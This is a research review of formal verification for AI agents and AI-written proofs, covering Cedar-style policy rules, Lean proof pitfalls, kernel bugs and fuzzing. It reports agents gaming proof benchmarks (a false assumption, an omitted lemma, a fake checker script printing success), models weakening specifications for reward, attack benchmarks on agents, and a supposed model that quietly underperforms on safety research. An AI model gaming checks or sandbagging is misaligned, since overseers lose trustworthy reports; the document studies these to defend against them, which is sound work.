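Cedar keeps no record of past requests, so it can't on its own express a rule such as "no approval may authorize two payments". The application has to keep the record and supply it with each request. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a policy language with a Lean core that keeps count itself, and found that such rules are easy to get wrong. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once, under two permissions that the program searches in order, B's first. Someone then extends the first permission to cover either file. If the agent now deletes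 A before B, it uses up that permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A again, which the original permissions forbade.

Agenra therefore also checks whether a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. On 51 test revisions, it approved all 21 that preserved these sequences and none of the other 30. A revision can pass this check and still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two preserves every old sequence but also allows an unwanted second email. The proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time and that the Python code translates the policy correctly.

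### What the rules block

AWS's explanation of Cedar gives no figures on how many harmful or legitimate actions the rules block. The published measurements come from benchmarks. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the policies of three benchmarks, which cover an airline's customer service, a voice assistant in a car and a medical records system. They judged that fixed rules could enforce 74 percent of the requirements, usually with a simple check such as whether the ticket belongs to the person cancelling it. They then ran agents with and without such rules. Sankar and colleagues did the same with five smaller models, on customer-service tasks and on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents.

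| Experiment | Violations or successful attacks, without and with rules | Tasks completed, without and with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, airline, GPT-5 | 20% of tasks, 0% | 68%, 70% |
| Hong and colleagues, car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% of tasks, 0% | 59%, 72% |
| Hong and colleagues, medical records, GPT-5 | 23% of tasks, 0% | 59%, 67% |
| Sankar and colleagues, customer service | At least 33 forbidden calls, 0 | 72.7%, 70.9% |
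| Sankar and colleagues, DTap, direct attacks | 57.9% of attacks, 5.9% | 53.1%, 12.5% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the rules that define a violation also block it. The effect on ordinary tasks is more informative. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents sometimes did better with rules because a refusal came with an explanation and they could try again. The explanation seems to matter, since completion in the customer-service experiment was 68.9 percent when the program only refused a call and 70.9 percent when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

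On DTap, the rules stopped most attacks but also most of the legitimate work. Sankar and colleagues had given the agents read-only permission, so any task that required changing data was bound to fail. The rules did not reduce completion in the telecom tasks, which required no changes.

Policies written by AI can also be too strict. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used Gemini 3 Pro to translate the 88 rules for medical records into Cedar, then checked recorded agent runs against the resulting policy. In three versions of the ordinary tasks, Cedar blocked 94 to 100 percent of the runs that tried to write to a record. On tasks designed to provoke violations, it blocked all such runs. A policy that blocks nearly every write hardly distinguishes harmful writes from legitimate ones, though Mondl and colleagues present the result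 as thorough coverage. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing. A live agent might have complied after a refusal, but a recorded agent can't respond to one. The experiment didn't measure how many tasks agents could still complete.

Counts of blocked calls alone are even weaker evidence. *POLAR* (2026) reports 1,745 blocked decisions by another such system and acknowledges that its log can't show how many prevented harm.

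### A permitted email can contain a lie

Suppose a hotel's agent may email only the address on a booking and may refund at most $100. A program can enforce both limits exactly by comparing the recipient with the booking and the amount with $100. But the agent could still tell the guest that the pool is open when the hotel's records show it is closed, without breaking either limit.

One requirement that Hong and colleagues judged impossible to enforce with fixed rules is that an agent should give only information it got from the user or its tools. If the agent makes a false statement in a chat instead of an email, there may be no tool call to refuse. Hong and colleagues mention Air Canada, which had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled.

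Developers can narrow the gap by giving the model less freedom to write. After a cancellation, ordinary code can display a fixed summary instead of one the model writes. Agenra can require that the body of an email come from a particular function, such as one that copies approved fields from a report. But that rule only checks which function produced the text, so the email will still be false if someone gives the function false data.

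Defenders of this approach reply that limiting consequences is valuable even if nobody judges the content. McCann's proofs are meant to govern the step from intention to effect, leaving what a model thinks or says to other methods. AWS calls the rules a "safety envelope" within which the agent can act freely, and argues that the rules are easier to reason about than the agent. Hong and colleagues add that a company worried about a single disastrous payment needs to rule that payment out, and a model that usually behaves well can't do that. Fixed rules also leave fewer cases to less reliable methods, such as a second language model that reviews the first.

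The reply is convincing when the harm requires one of the agent's own tools. The hotel's agent can't refund more than $100, whatever it writes. The reply is much weaker when a person acts on the agent's words. The guest who books a room for the pool uses their own money, so no rule on the agent's tools applies. AgentCore's policies have also supported Guardrails, Amazon's content filters, since June 2026, according to Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026). These filters can catch some harmful text, but the proofs about Cedar don't cover how the filters classify text.

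## How can a checked proof still mislead?

A proof checked in Lean can mislead readers, who usually take the check to mean that the sentence in the paper, or the claim about the software, is true. The sentence or claim may still be false if the formal statement differs from it, if nothing can meet the formal statement's assumptions, or if a bug made the checker accept a false proof. A theorem about software can also describe a model that doesn't match the code, as with the AI-written TLA+ models. Many of the best-documented cases come from mathematics, but software specifications go wrong in the same ways.

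### The statement is wrong

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a formal version that looks right:

∀ a, b, c, n ∈ ℕ: n ≥ 3 ⟹ aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, ℕ includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a definition because a statement can be well formed without being true.

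Someone would notice this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum. A correct version requires a single point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. If the translator swaps the order, requiring only that every y has some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), the statement holds for every function, because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a very short proof without any warning that the statement was mistranslated.

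The formal statement can also be correct but cover less than the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. According to the Xena Project, 290 of the theorems in them have Lean code, and for around 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who sees Lean code next to a paper may assume that it covers the main result.

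The main defence is for a person to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. An expert can do this in a few seconds for the version of Fermat's theorem above. The statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem, currently depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib, Lean's carefully reviewed mathematics library. In October, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of code that define its terms, and the blog's author has met nobody who claims to have checked all the difficult definitions.

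The author considers Axiom's proof of this statement the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof rules out some errors, such as a wrong definition that leaves a real group off the list, because the statement would then be false and have no proof. But an unnecessary extra entry could go unnoticed, because "every finite simple group is on this list" stays true if the list gets longer.

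Reviewers also miss conventions hidden in a library. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a textbook statement that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. An AI agent translated it into Lean almost word for word. But Mathlib defines the "inverse" of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions without containing the identity, so the Lean statement is false. Three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10.

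The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can redefine a familiar symbol and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's theorem. A tool called Comparator prevents this by letting a person write the statement in advance and have someone else, or an AI, supply the proof. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, Comparator checks that the submitted proof is about the same statement with the same definitions and uses only permitted axioms.

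Comparator can't detect a mistake in the person's own statement. It also needs supervision when the solver has to fill in part of the statement. Reservoir, Lean's package site, describes a challenge that asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The challenge's author hopes for "true" or "false", but a solver can submit the Riemann hypothesis itself, because every statement is equivalent to itself.

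### How often AI translations go wrong

Zhang and colleagues had eight AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 points out of 10 for faithfulness. Of the translations by an agent based on GPT-5.2, 87.2 percent compiled but only 57.7 percent were accepted. Three people reviewed the 67 that compiled but were rejected, and for 54 of them a majority agreed that the translation was wrong.

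Lean's error messages helped the agent produce more correct translations, but also more wrong ones that compiled. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, 45 of which the judges accepted. With Lean's feedback, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. An agent that keeps editing a statement until it compiles can easily change the statement's meaning. In one of the agent's wrong translations, a condition about every loop in a region no longer depended on the loop and always held.

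Newer models make far fewer such errors. Without tools, 94.3 percent of GPT-6 Astra's translations compiled, as did 96.0 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of them, but a closer review found real errors in only four of those. Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so it partly judged its own work, and the textbooks may have been in both models' training data.

As translations improve, a judge's rejections become less likely to be correct. Suppose a judge misclassifies 10 percent of good translations and 10 percent of bad ones. If 30 of 100 translations are bad, it rejects 27 bad ones and 7 good ones, so most of its rejections are correct. If 10 of 1,000 are bad, it rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, so most of its rejections are wrong.

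Software specifications seem to be harder to get right. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the possible errors with a program that must find the first 20 in the sorted list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. If the specification requires only that the returned position contain a 20, a verifier will certify a program that returns the position of the last one. If the specification doesn't allow the program to return −1 when the number is missing, a correct program will fail verification.

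Agarwal and colleagues asked six AI agents to write Verus specifications for 581 programming problems. They then ran each specification on the official tests and on "hacks", inputs that human competitors had designed to break faulty solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed for 77.8 percent of the problems, and those of the other leading models passed for 51.1 to 57.8 percent. A language model that only read the specifications missed 26 percent of the failures that running them revealed. The tests can still miss errors on other inputs.

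Other checks miss many errors. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), which uses problems from real software, an AI judge found that 36 percent of the Claude Opus 4.8 specifications that passed all four other checks didn't match the request. *VerusEval* (2026) compares specifications with reference versions. Fewer than half of those that Verus accepted could be proved equivalent to the reference. Some of the others may also be equivalent, since each proof attempt was limited to 20 seconds.

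### Nothing can meet the assumptions

A vacuous theorem is true only because its assumptions can never be met. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took the correct step "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45" and made it false by changing the 45 to 51. They gave the false step to Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Kimina had declared x to be a real number when translating the correct step, but this time it declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so any conclusion follows from that assumption, including 51. Lean would be right to accept a proof of the translated theorem, but the proof would give no evidence about the step Kimina was asked to translate.

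To find out how common this is, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and had GPT-5.2 write a subtly false version of each. Eight AI systems translated both versions, and another model tried to prove or refute the translations in Lean. A faithful translation of a false step must also be false, so a proof of the translation shows that the translator changed the meaning. A few altered steps were still true, but a panel of language models judged that 97.8 percent of the alterations had made the step false.

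The four models trained specially for translation often turned false steps into provable statements. This makes them least reliable when the reasoning may be wrong, which is when people most need them. On the three harder sets of problems, Goedel made this mistake most often, even though it was the best of the four at translating correct steps. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made it much less often. Cornish and colleagues suspect the mistake is a side effect of training, because specialised translators learn to produce statements that Lean can prove.

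The most direct defence against a vacuous theorem is to prove that something meets its assumptions, as LARK does for its GPU kernels. Anyone who tried this for Kimina's statement would have to find a whole number x with 3^x = 5, and would notice that none exists. But a single example doesn't show that the assumptions cover the cases people care about. If the payment theorem assumed that nobody ever approves a request, the empty starting state would meet that assumption, but the theorem would cover no payments.

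*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an automatic check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and reruns the same proof. If the proof still works, it didn't depend on the conclusion, probably because the assumptions contradict each other. A formula from a reference work on mathematical functions prompted the check. A language model's translation of the Lean statement back into ordinary language had seemed faithful, but two of the statement's assumptions about the zeros of a function could not both hold. The check can miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use.

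Engineers can also introduce a bug on purpose and confirm that the proof fails, as the payment proof does when workers check an approval without claiming it. Or they can look for a useless program that satisfies the specification, like the sorting function that always returns the empty list. According to *claimcheck* (2026), a system called AlphaVerus looks for such programs because a model rewarded for verified code otherwise learns to weaken the specification.

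Such tests find only the errors that the chosen changes expose. Cornish and colleagues note that a translator could score perfectly on their benchmark by turning every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1.

### Axioms and unfinished proofs

A proof can also rest on a claim that nobody has proved. In Lean, the word `sorry` fills a gap in an unfinished proof, and an axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those in other files, and the list also shows any remaining `sorry`. Most of Mathlib uses only three standard axioms, so an unfamiliar one is worth checking.

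The list of axioms a proof depends on doesn't include assumptions in the theorem itself. A result that begins "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" can have an ordinary list. The list can also change for harmless reasons. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* shows a one-line proof that depends on two standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and on three in Lean 4.36.0, although the theorem means the same in both. The list changes because the newer version finds a different proof of a fact in Lean's own library.

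### The proof checker is wrong

An error in the proof checker is rarer but could make any statement provable. In July 2026, such an error led Lean to accept a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

Ramana Kumar wrote the false disproof with AI assistance and published it on 25 July. It contained no `sorry` and also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which every other statement follows, and reported the bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) recounts that the Lean team had a fix within an hour and that a corrected version came out the same day.

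The official checker skipped a test for an unusual kind of definition. An earlier stage of Lean normally catches the error, but someone can bypass that stage. Nanoda, a second checker, ran that test but had a different bug, which its developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The false disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because part of its code was translated from the official code.

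The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug also affected Comparator and advises anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

Rocq had a comparable flaw. Rocq must reject recursive functions that might never finish, because such a function could serve as a "proof" of anything. Red Hat (2026) recorded an error in this test in August. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72703*, the error dated back to version 8.20, when Rocq was still called Coq, and version 9.2.0 fixed it. The error made a contradiction provable without any axioms, so listing a proof's axioms would not have revealed it.

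People disagree about how much a second checker helps. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created Isabelle, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that the main one had accepted. Independent checkers also need a stored copy of the complete proof, which takes up a lot of memory. Paulson compares using a second checker to towing a spare car that also fails when the first one breaks down.

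De Moura argues that independent checking still works, because Kumar's proof needed two separate bugs and an outdated version of nanoda to pass. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI later used a specialised security AI to find more bugs in Lean's checker, and nanoda caught all of them. This supports de Moura's view, although Selsam was deliberately looking for bugs and nobody had relied on a false proof. A second checker helps only if its developers didn't copy the first one's mistakes.

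Developers can also prove that a checker is correct. Claude wrote such a checker for Lean, con-leche, under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Its proof shows that con-leche can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. However, de Moura points out that Lean's official checker checked this proof, and that the compiler could still introduce errors. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same method. An error in Lean's compiler is unlikely to occur in Rust's as well.

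*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people used con-leche in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. The current method of rechecking proofs doesn't work for the largest collections, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

A checked proof can mislead even when the checker is correct, if another part of Lean reports the wrong result. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a meaningless proof that received Lean 4.33.1's usual sign of approval. The error was in a function that handles text, and the developers have since fixed it.

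### Four questions for a reader

The Xena Project suggests four questions for anyone who reads that Lean has checked a result, especially if AI wrote the code.

1. **Does the formal statement match the claim?** Find the main theorem and read it together with its definitions. Its name proves nothing, since anyone can call a statement `TheRiemannHypothesis`. If Mathlib has a reviewed version of the statement, check that the proof uses it.
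2. **Does the code compile?** Run it in a sandbox, a closed environment that protects the rest of the computer, because Lean code can delete files. This can take a lot of hardware. The blog's author ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
3. **Does the proof use only the expected axioms?** Have Lean print the list, and find out where any unfamiliar axiom comes from.
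4. **Does a second checker accept the proof?** Use current versions of both, and preferably a second one that doesn't share code with the first.

For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody has yet answered all four questions, though the blog's author has no reason to expect the papers to fail. For a proof about software, the first question must also cover whether the formal model matches the code.

Artificial Wasteland, a website that publishes machine-checked results, applied the questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted all of them. But two files no longer compiled in the current version of Lean, and eight theorems in the others used a standard axiom that the site hadn't listed. Thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. This is a small sample from one site, but it suggests that readers should spend most of their time on the first question, which they can't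 answer with a checker.

Even four good answers don't show that a paper's written proof is correct, because Lean checks only the formal proof. For example, OpenAI proved that a solution to the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's written proof doesn't match its Lean proof. This objection doesn't refute the formal theorem, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) includes in a list of formalized results.

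Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. In a technical sense, this problem is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. But the result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't show that any particular translation is wrong.

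## What do proofs find that tests miss, and the reverse?

The most direct comparison comes from a project that turned existing tests into theorems. The OSS-Fuzz service tests many open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. For each library, developers write a harness, a short program that passes those inputs to some of the library's functions. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in work Anthropic did with the company Theorem.

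The project used the harnesses as specifications. As Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe it, a compiler turns a library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that make the program crash on an illegal memory access or other undefined behaviour. A fixed tool then combines the program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates a theorem of this form:

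∀ x, e: size(x) < 64 MB ⟹ P ends normally on input x in environment e

P is the program, and e is everything the model does not specify, such as how the operating system responds to a request and where it places data in memory. A program that ends normally does not crash, fail a check or loop forever. Claude writes the proof, and Rocq checks it.

If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem about the repaired version. An agent could make the proof easy by changing the library to do almost nothing, so the project penalises changes, gives credit for proving which inputs a change affects, and logs every change for an audit.

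Claude worked through 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. Some occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, one bug let certain inputs overflow a buffer in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

Random tests miss such bugs because the inputs that trigger them are rare. If a fraction p of inputs triggers a bug, the chance that N independent random tests find it is

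1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a bug occurs only when four particular bytes have one particular value, so a random test has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering it. A hundred million such tests would have about a 2 percent chance of finding it. Fuzzers do better because they keep inputs that reach new code and alter them, but they still have to generate an input that triggers the bug. A proof attempt has to cover the rare case when it reaches the line of code where that case matters.

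### The size of the proofs

OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of Rocq proofs in total, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes an even longer proof, which AI agents wrote about xv6, a small operating system kernel used for teaching. For comparison, *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives the figures for CompCert, a C compiler that people verified by hand.

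| Software | Size | Lines of proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 6,000 lines | 32,000 | 5 per line |
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 per line |
| Typical program from the 123 libraries | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 | 33 per instruction |
| xv6 | 8,725 instructions | 1.6 million | 183 per instruction |

The ratios aren't strictly comparable, since the last two proofs are about machine code and the xv6 proof also covers programs that run on the kernel. But they show how much proof AI agents can now produce. Rocq checks every step, so nobody has to read most of the proof, but people still have to trust the harnesses, the theorem statements, the models of RISC-V and Linux, and Rocq itself.

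Google DeepMind's proofs about the software behind Signal have the same structure. A mistake in their specifications or processor description could leave every proof valid without showing that the software works as intended.

Both projects concern ordinary software, and neither verified a neural network, a GPU kernel or an agent. The method should carry over most easily to the conventional parts of an AI system, such as the code that reads uploaded files. The other parts would need more work. For example, the model of Linux covers only single-threaded programs, while serving software has many threads and a GPU kernel has thousands.

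### One way of calling a library

A fuzzing harness is a narrow specification. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data in pieces. Suppose the data are 64 bytes long and a program requests 40 bytes twice. Only 24 bytes remain for the second request, but the library checks it against the full length of 64 and allows it. The library then reads 16 bytes past the end of the data.

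The library's harness opens the data, reads it once and closes it. On a first read, the full length and the remaining length are the same, so the theorem "this harness never crashes" is true and has a proof. The proof doesn't cover a second read, though a user who hears that the library is "verified" might reasonably expect one to work.

For 29 of the libraries with published proofs, Lim and colleagues measured the share of each library's functions that appear in the harness. The average was 22.1 percent. The share was 58 percent for zlib, a widely used compression library, and 0.8 percent for pupnp, a networking library.

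A different kind of proposed harness treats its input as a list of instructions, such as "open", "read 40 bytes" and "close", and skips any instruction that would misuse the library. Every legal order of calls then corresponds to some input, so a proof about all inputs covers every program that uses the functions in the harness correctly. AI agents wrote such harnesses for the 29 libraries, and people reviewed them. The harnesses include 89.3 percent of the functions on average.

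Lim and colleagues haven't proved that these harnesses never crash. Such a proof needs an invariant that holds after any number of calls. For the example library, the invariant is that the current position never exceeds the length of the data, and the faulty version breaks it on the second read, when the position moves from 40 to 80. Real libraries need much more complicated invariants. Ordinary fuzzing with the harnesses has already exposed new bugs, though.

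Freedom from crashes is also a modest property, since a payment service can pay a hotel twice without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. Some harnesses also check such rules, for example that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, and a proof about such a harness establishes that the rule holds. But to rule out most logic bugs this way, someone first has to write down the rule they would break.

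### Bugs that turn up while writing the proof

Writing down the rule that code should follow often exposes a bug. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, November 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 translated 4,071 functions of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. Each translation had to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before an agent tried to prove anything about it. The proofs led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

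Those tests and proofs checked the same functions, but a theorem has to cover cases that a tester may not think of, such as an object that changes a dictionary while Python is searching it, or a number that exceeds the C code's maximum by one. Python's manual barely covers such cases, so the agents had to state what should happen. A report is not a confirmed bug, and the accepted copies cover only about 16 percent of CPython.

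A proof can even find a bug before there is any code to test. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a planned rule for the balances that users of the Monad blockchain must keep in reserve. The rule was still only a written document when engineers tried to prove in Rocq that users could always pay their fees and found a flaw in the design. They later proved that the C++ function implementing the rule behaves like the Rocq model.

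The work on xv6 shows that a proof attempt can also expose errors in its own assumptions. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports that the work uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel, some of which would crash it, and another in the formal model of the RISC-V processor. That model is part of the trusted base, so a successful proof would not have shown that it was correct. The agents found the error because they had to reason about compiled code in detail, but they might have missed an error that made the proof easier.

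### Bugs outside the theorem

Any bug that testing finds in verified software must lie somewhere the proof did not reach. In the classic example, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs with a well-defined result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared what the compiled versions did. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tried sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

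One of the compilers was CompCert, whose main theorem is that the compiled program behaves like the source program. Csmith found wrong results in CompCert too, but they came from the front end, the early stages of translation, which the proof did not then cover. Another fault was in the model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, although the 16 bits available can hold nothing lower than −32,768. After the developers fixed the bugs, about six processor-years of testing found no further wrong code from CompCert. Csmith found no errors in its optimisation stages, where other compilers had many.

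*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One of the tool bugs could cause a verifier crash to count as a successful proof.

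A more recent case involves lean-zip, a version of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is

size(d) < 2³⁰ bytes ⟹ decompress(compress(d, level)) = d

The proof covers all data below one gigabyte at every compression level. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher had Claude attack the code, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know it was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of nearly 106 million executions.

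They found two bugs, and a 156-byte ZIP file can trigger either one. In both cases, the file falsely claims to contain an enormous amount of data:

- **The archive reader** requests as much memory as the file claims to need and crashes. This code is part of lean-zip, but nobody had proved anything about it.
- **Lean's runtime**, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program, adds 24 bytes of its own to a request for memory. If the file claims 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and can then write far more data than fits.

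The overflow in the runtime was in the trusted base, and it affected every version of Lean up to then.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own Lean code. This isn't all due to the proofs, because Lean itself already rules out many such errors. The round-trip theorem doesn't show that the code compresses anything, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover damaged files, which are what an attacker would send.

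Developers of verified software can run this kind of test themselves. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker meant to run inside the Linux kernel and proved to accept only valid certificates. Its developers fuzzed it with about 64 million altered certificates, alongside an unverified checker. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, while the other checker sometimes performed undefined arithmetic or reached internal warnings that can halt the machine. *Keel* explains why a proved program still needs fuzzing: "Fuzzing cannot add to a proof, but it tests what the proof trusts". Keel's proof assumes, among other things, that the C compiler and real memory match the formal model of C.

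In these cases, researchers who looked hard for bugs in the proved parts found almost none. The bugs were at the edges of those parts, so a tester with limited time should start there. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test these edges, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

### The edges of AI systems

Proofs about GPU kernels cover a program in CUDA, PTX or a similar language, but not the compiler that turns it into instructions for a particular GPU. Audiences at talks often asked Donaldson, who led a project to verify that GPU kernels have no data races, whether anyone could trust the GPU compiler. A student in the group then built a version of Csmith for GPU programs, which found more than 50 compiler bugs, most of them in commercial products.

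Graphics programs were harder to test. GPUs may round differently, so there is no single correct image to compare with. The group's tool, GraphicsFuzz, starts from one program and makes variants that should produce the same image, for example by adding code that never runs. It runs the original and the variants on the same GPU. A clearly different image means the compiler has a bug. The tool found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver the group tested. One bug let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs.

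This approach, called metamorphic testing, suits neural networks for the same reason. Nobody can say which logits a large model should produce, but engineers can check that the logits don't change when the server splits a prompt into chunks, as Qin and colleagues did with vLLM and SGLang.

Tests can also miss bugs in AI software that appear only rarely. The 2025 bug in how Claude chose the most likely tokens, for example, appeared only for certain batch sizes and configurations. Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* describes a method that chooses tests by reasoning about a program's structure. With random tests, a bug that is a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as many tests to find. Theorem Labs says that with its method the effort grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so making a bug a thousand times rarer would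 add a fixed amount of work. Theorem Labs demonstrated the method on a bug that was already known, which is easier than finding a new one.

### What AI still fails to prove

Even when a formal model is finished, AI agents often can't yet prove its properties. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collects 265 properties of TLA+ models, mostly of real systems such as databases and processor caches. Coding agents based on GPT models attempted 70 of them, and the best, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31, or 44 percent.

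One task concerns Raft, the algorithm behind Etcd. The claim is that two different servers never lead in the same election round. As with the hotel payments, the claim is too weak to prove by induction on its own, because it says nothing about how a server became leader. The agent had to find a stronger invariant, namely that every leader has votes from a majority and that no server votes for two candidates in the same round. With n servers, any two majorities A and B satisfy

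|A| + |B| > n ⟹ A ∩ B ≠ ∅

Two leaders in the same round would therefore share a voter. That server voted only once, so the two leaders are the same server.

An agent succeeded with this model, but many of the others have more kinds of steps, and a proof must show that every one preserves the invariant. Cheng and colleagues found that success depended heavily on how an agent chose the invariants and divided up the proof, and that repeatedly calling an automated solver achieved little.

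Some agents tried to cheat. One added a false assumption, from which anything can be proved. Another relied on a lemma whose proof it had left out. A third replaced the proof checker with a script that printed "All 214 obligations proved". The benchmark blocks all three by keeping the assumptions fixed, tracking which lemmas each proof uses, and rechecking the result on a clean machine.

The 44 percent partly reflects the benchmark developers' practice of retiring properties once agents can prove them easily. With the same tools, agents have also proved properties that had no machine-checked proof before, including several for the logs databases use to recover from crashes.

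Engineers who can't get a proof can still search a small version of the formal model exhaustively. Donaldson's group did this for the rules that govern loops and branches in SPIR-V, a language for GPU programs. All the problems they found showed up in small programs, and after the rules were fixed, a search of considerably larger programs found no more. This falls short of a proof, but Donaldson compares it to a more systematic kind of testing. Many claims about AI systems would be better supported if someone had done such a search.

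### Claims that need measurement

A proof covers every input within a model, but measurement is needed to check whether the model matches the world. LARK's developers, for example, compared the instructions in their model with a real GPU. Assumptions about people and other companies' software also need to be checked by measurement. Some properties have no formal model, so measurement is the only evidence for them.

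For example, a developer might suspect that a model tries less hard on safety research without disclosing it. The developer could give the model coding tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. The model might complete 16 percent of the graded items when the purpose is to make AI more capable, and 10 percent when it is safety research.

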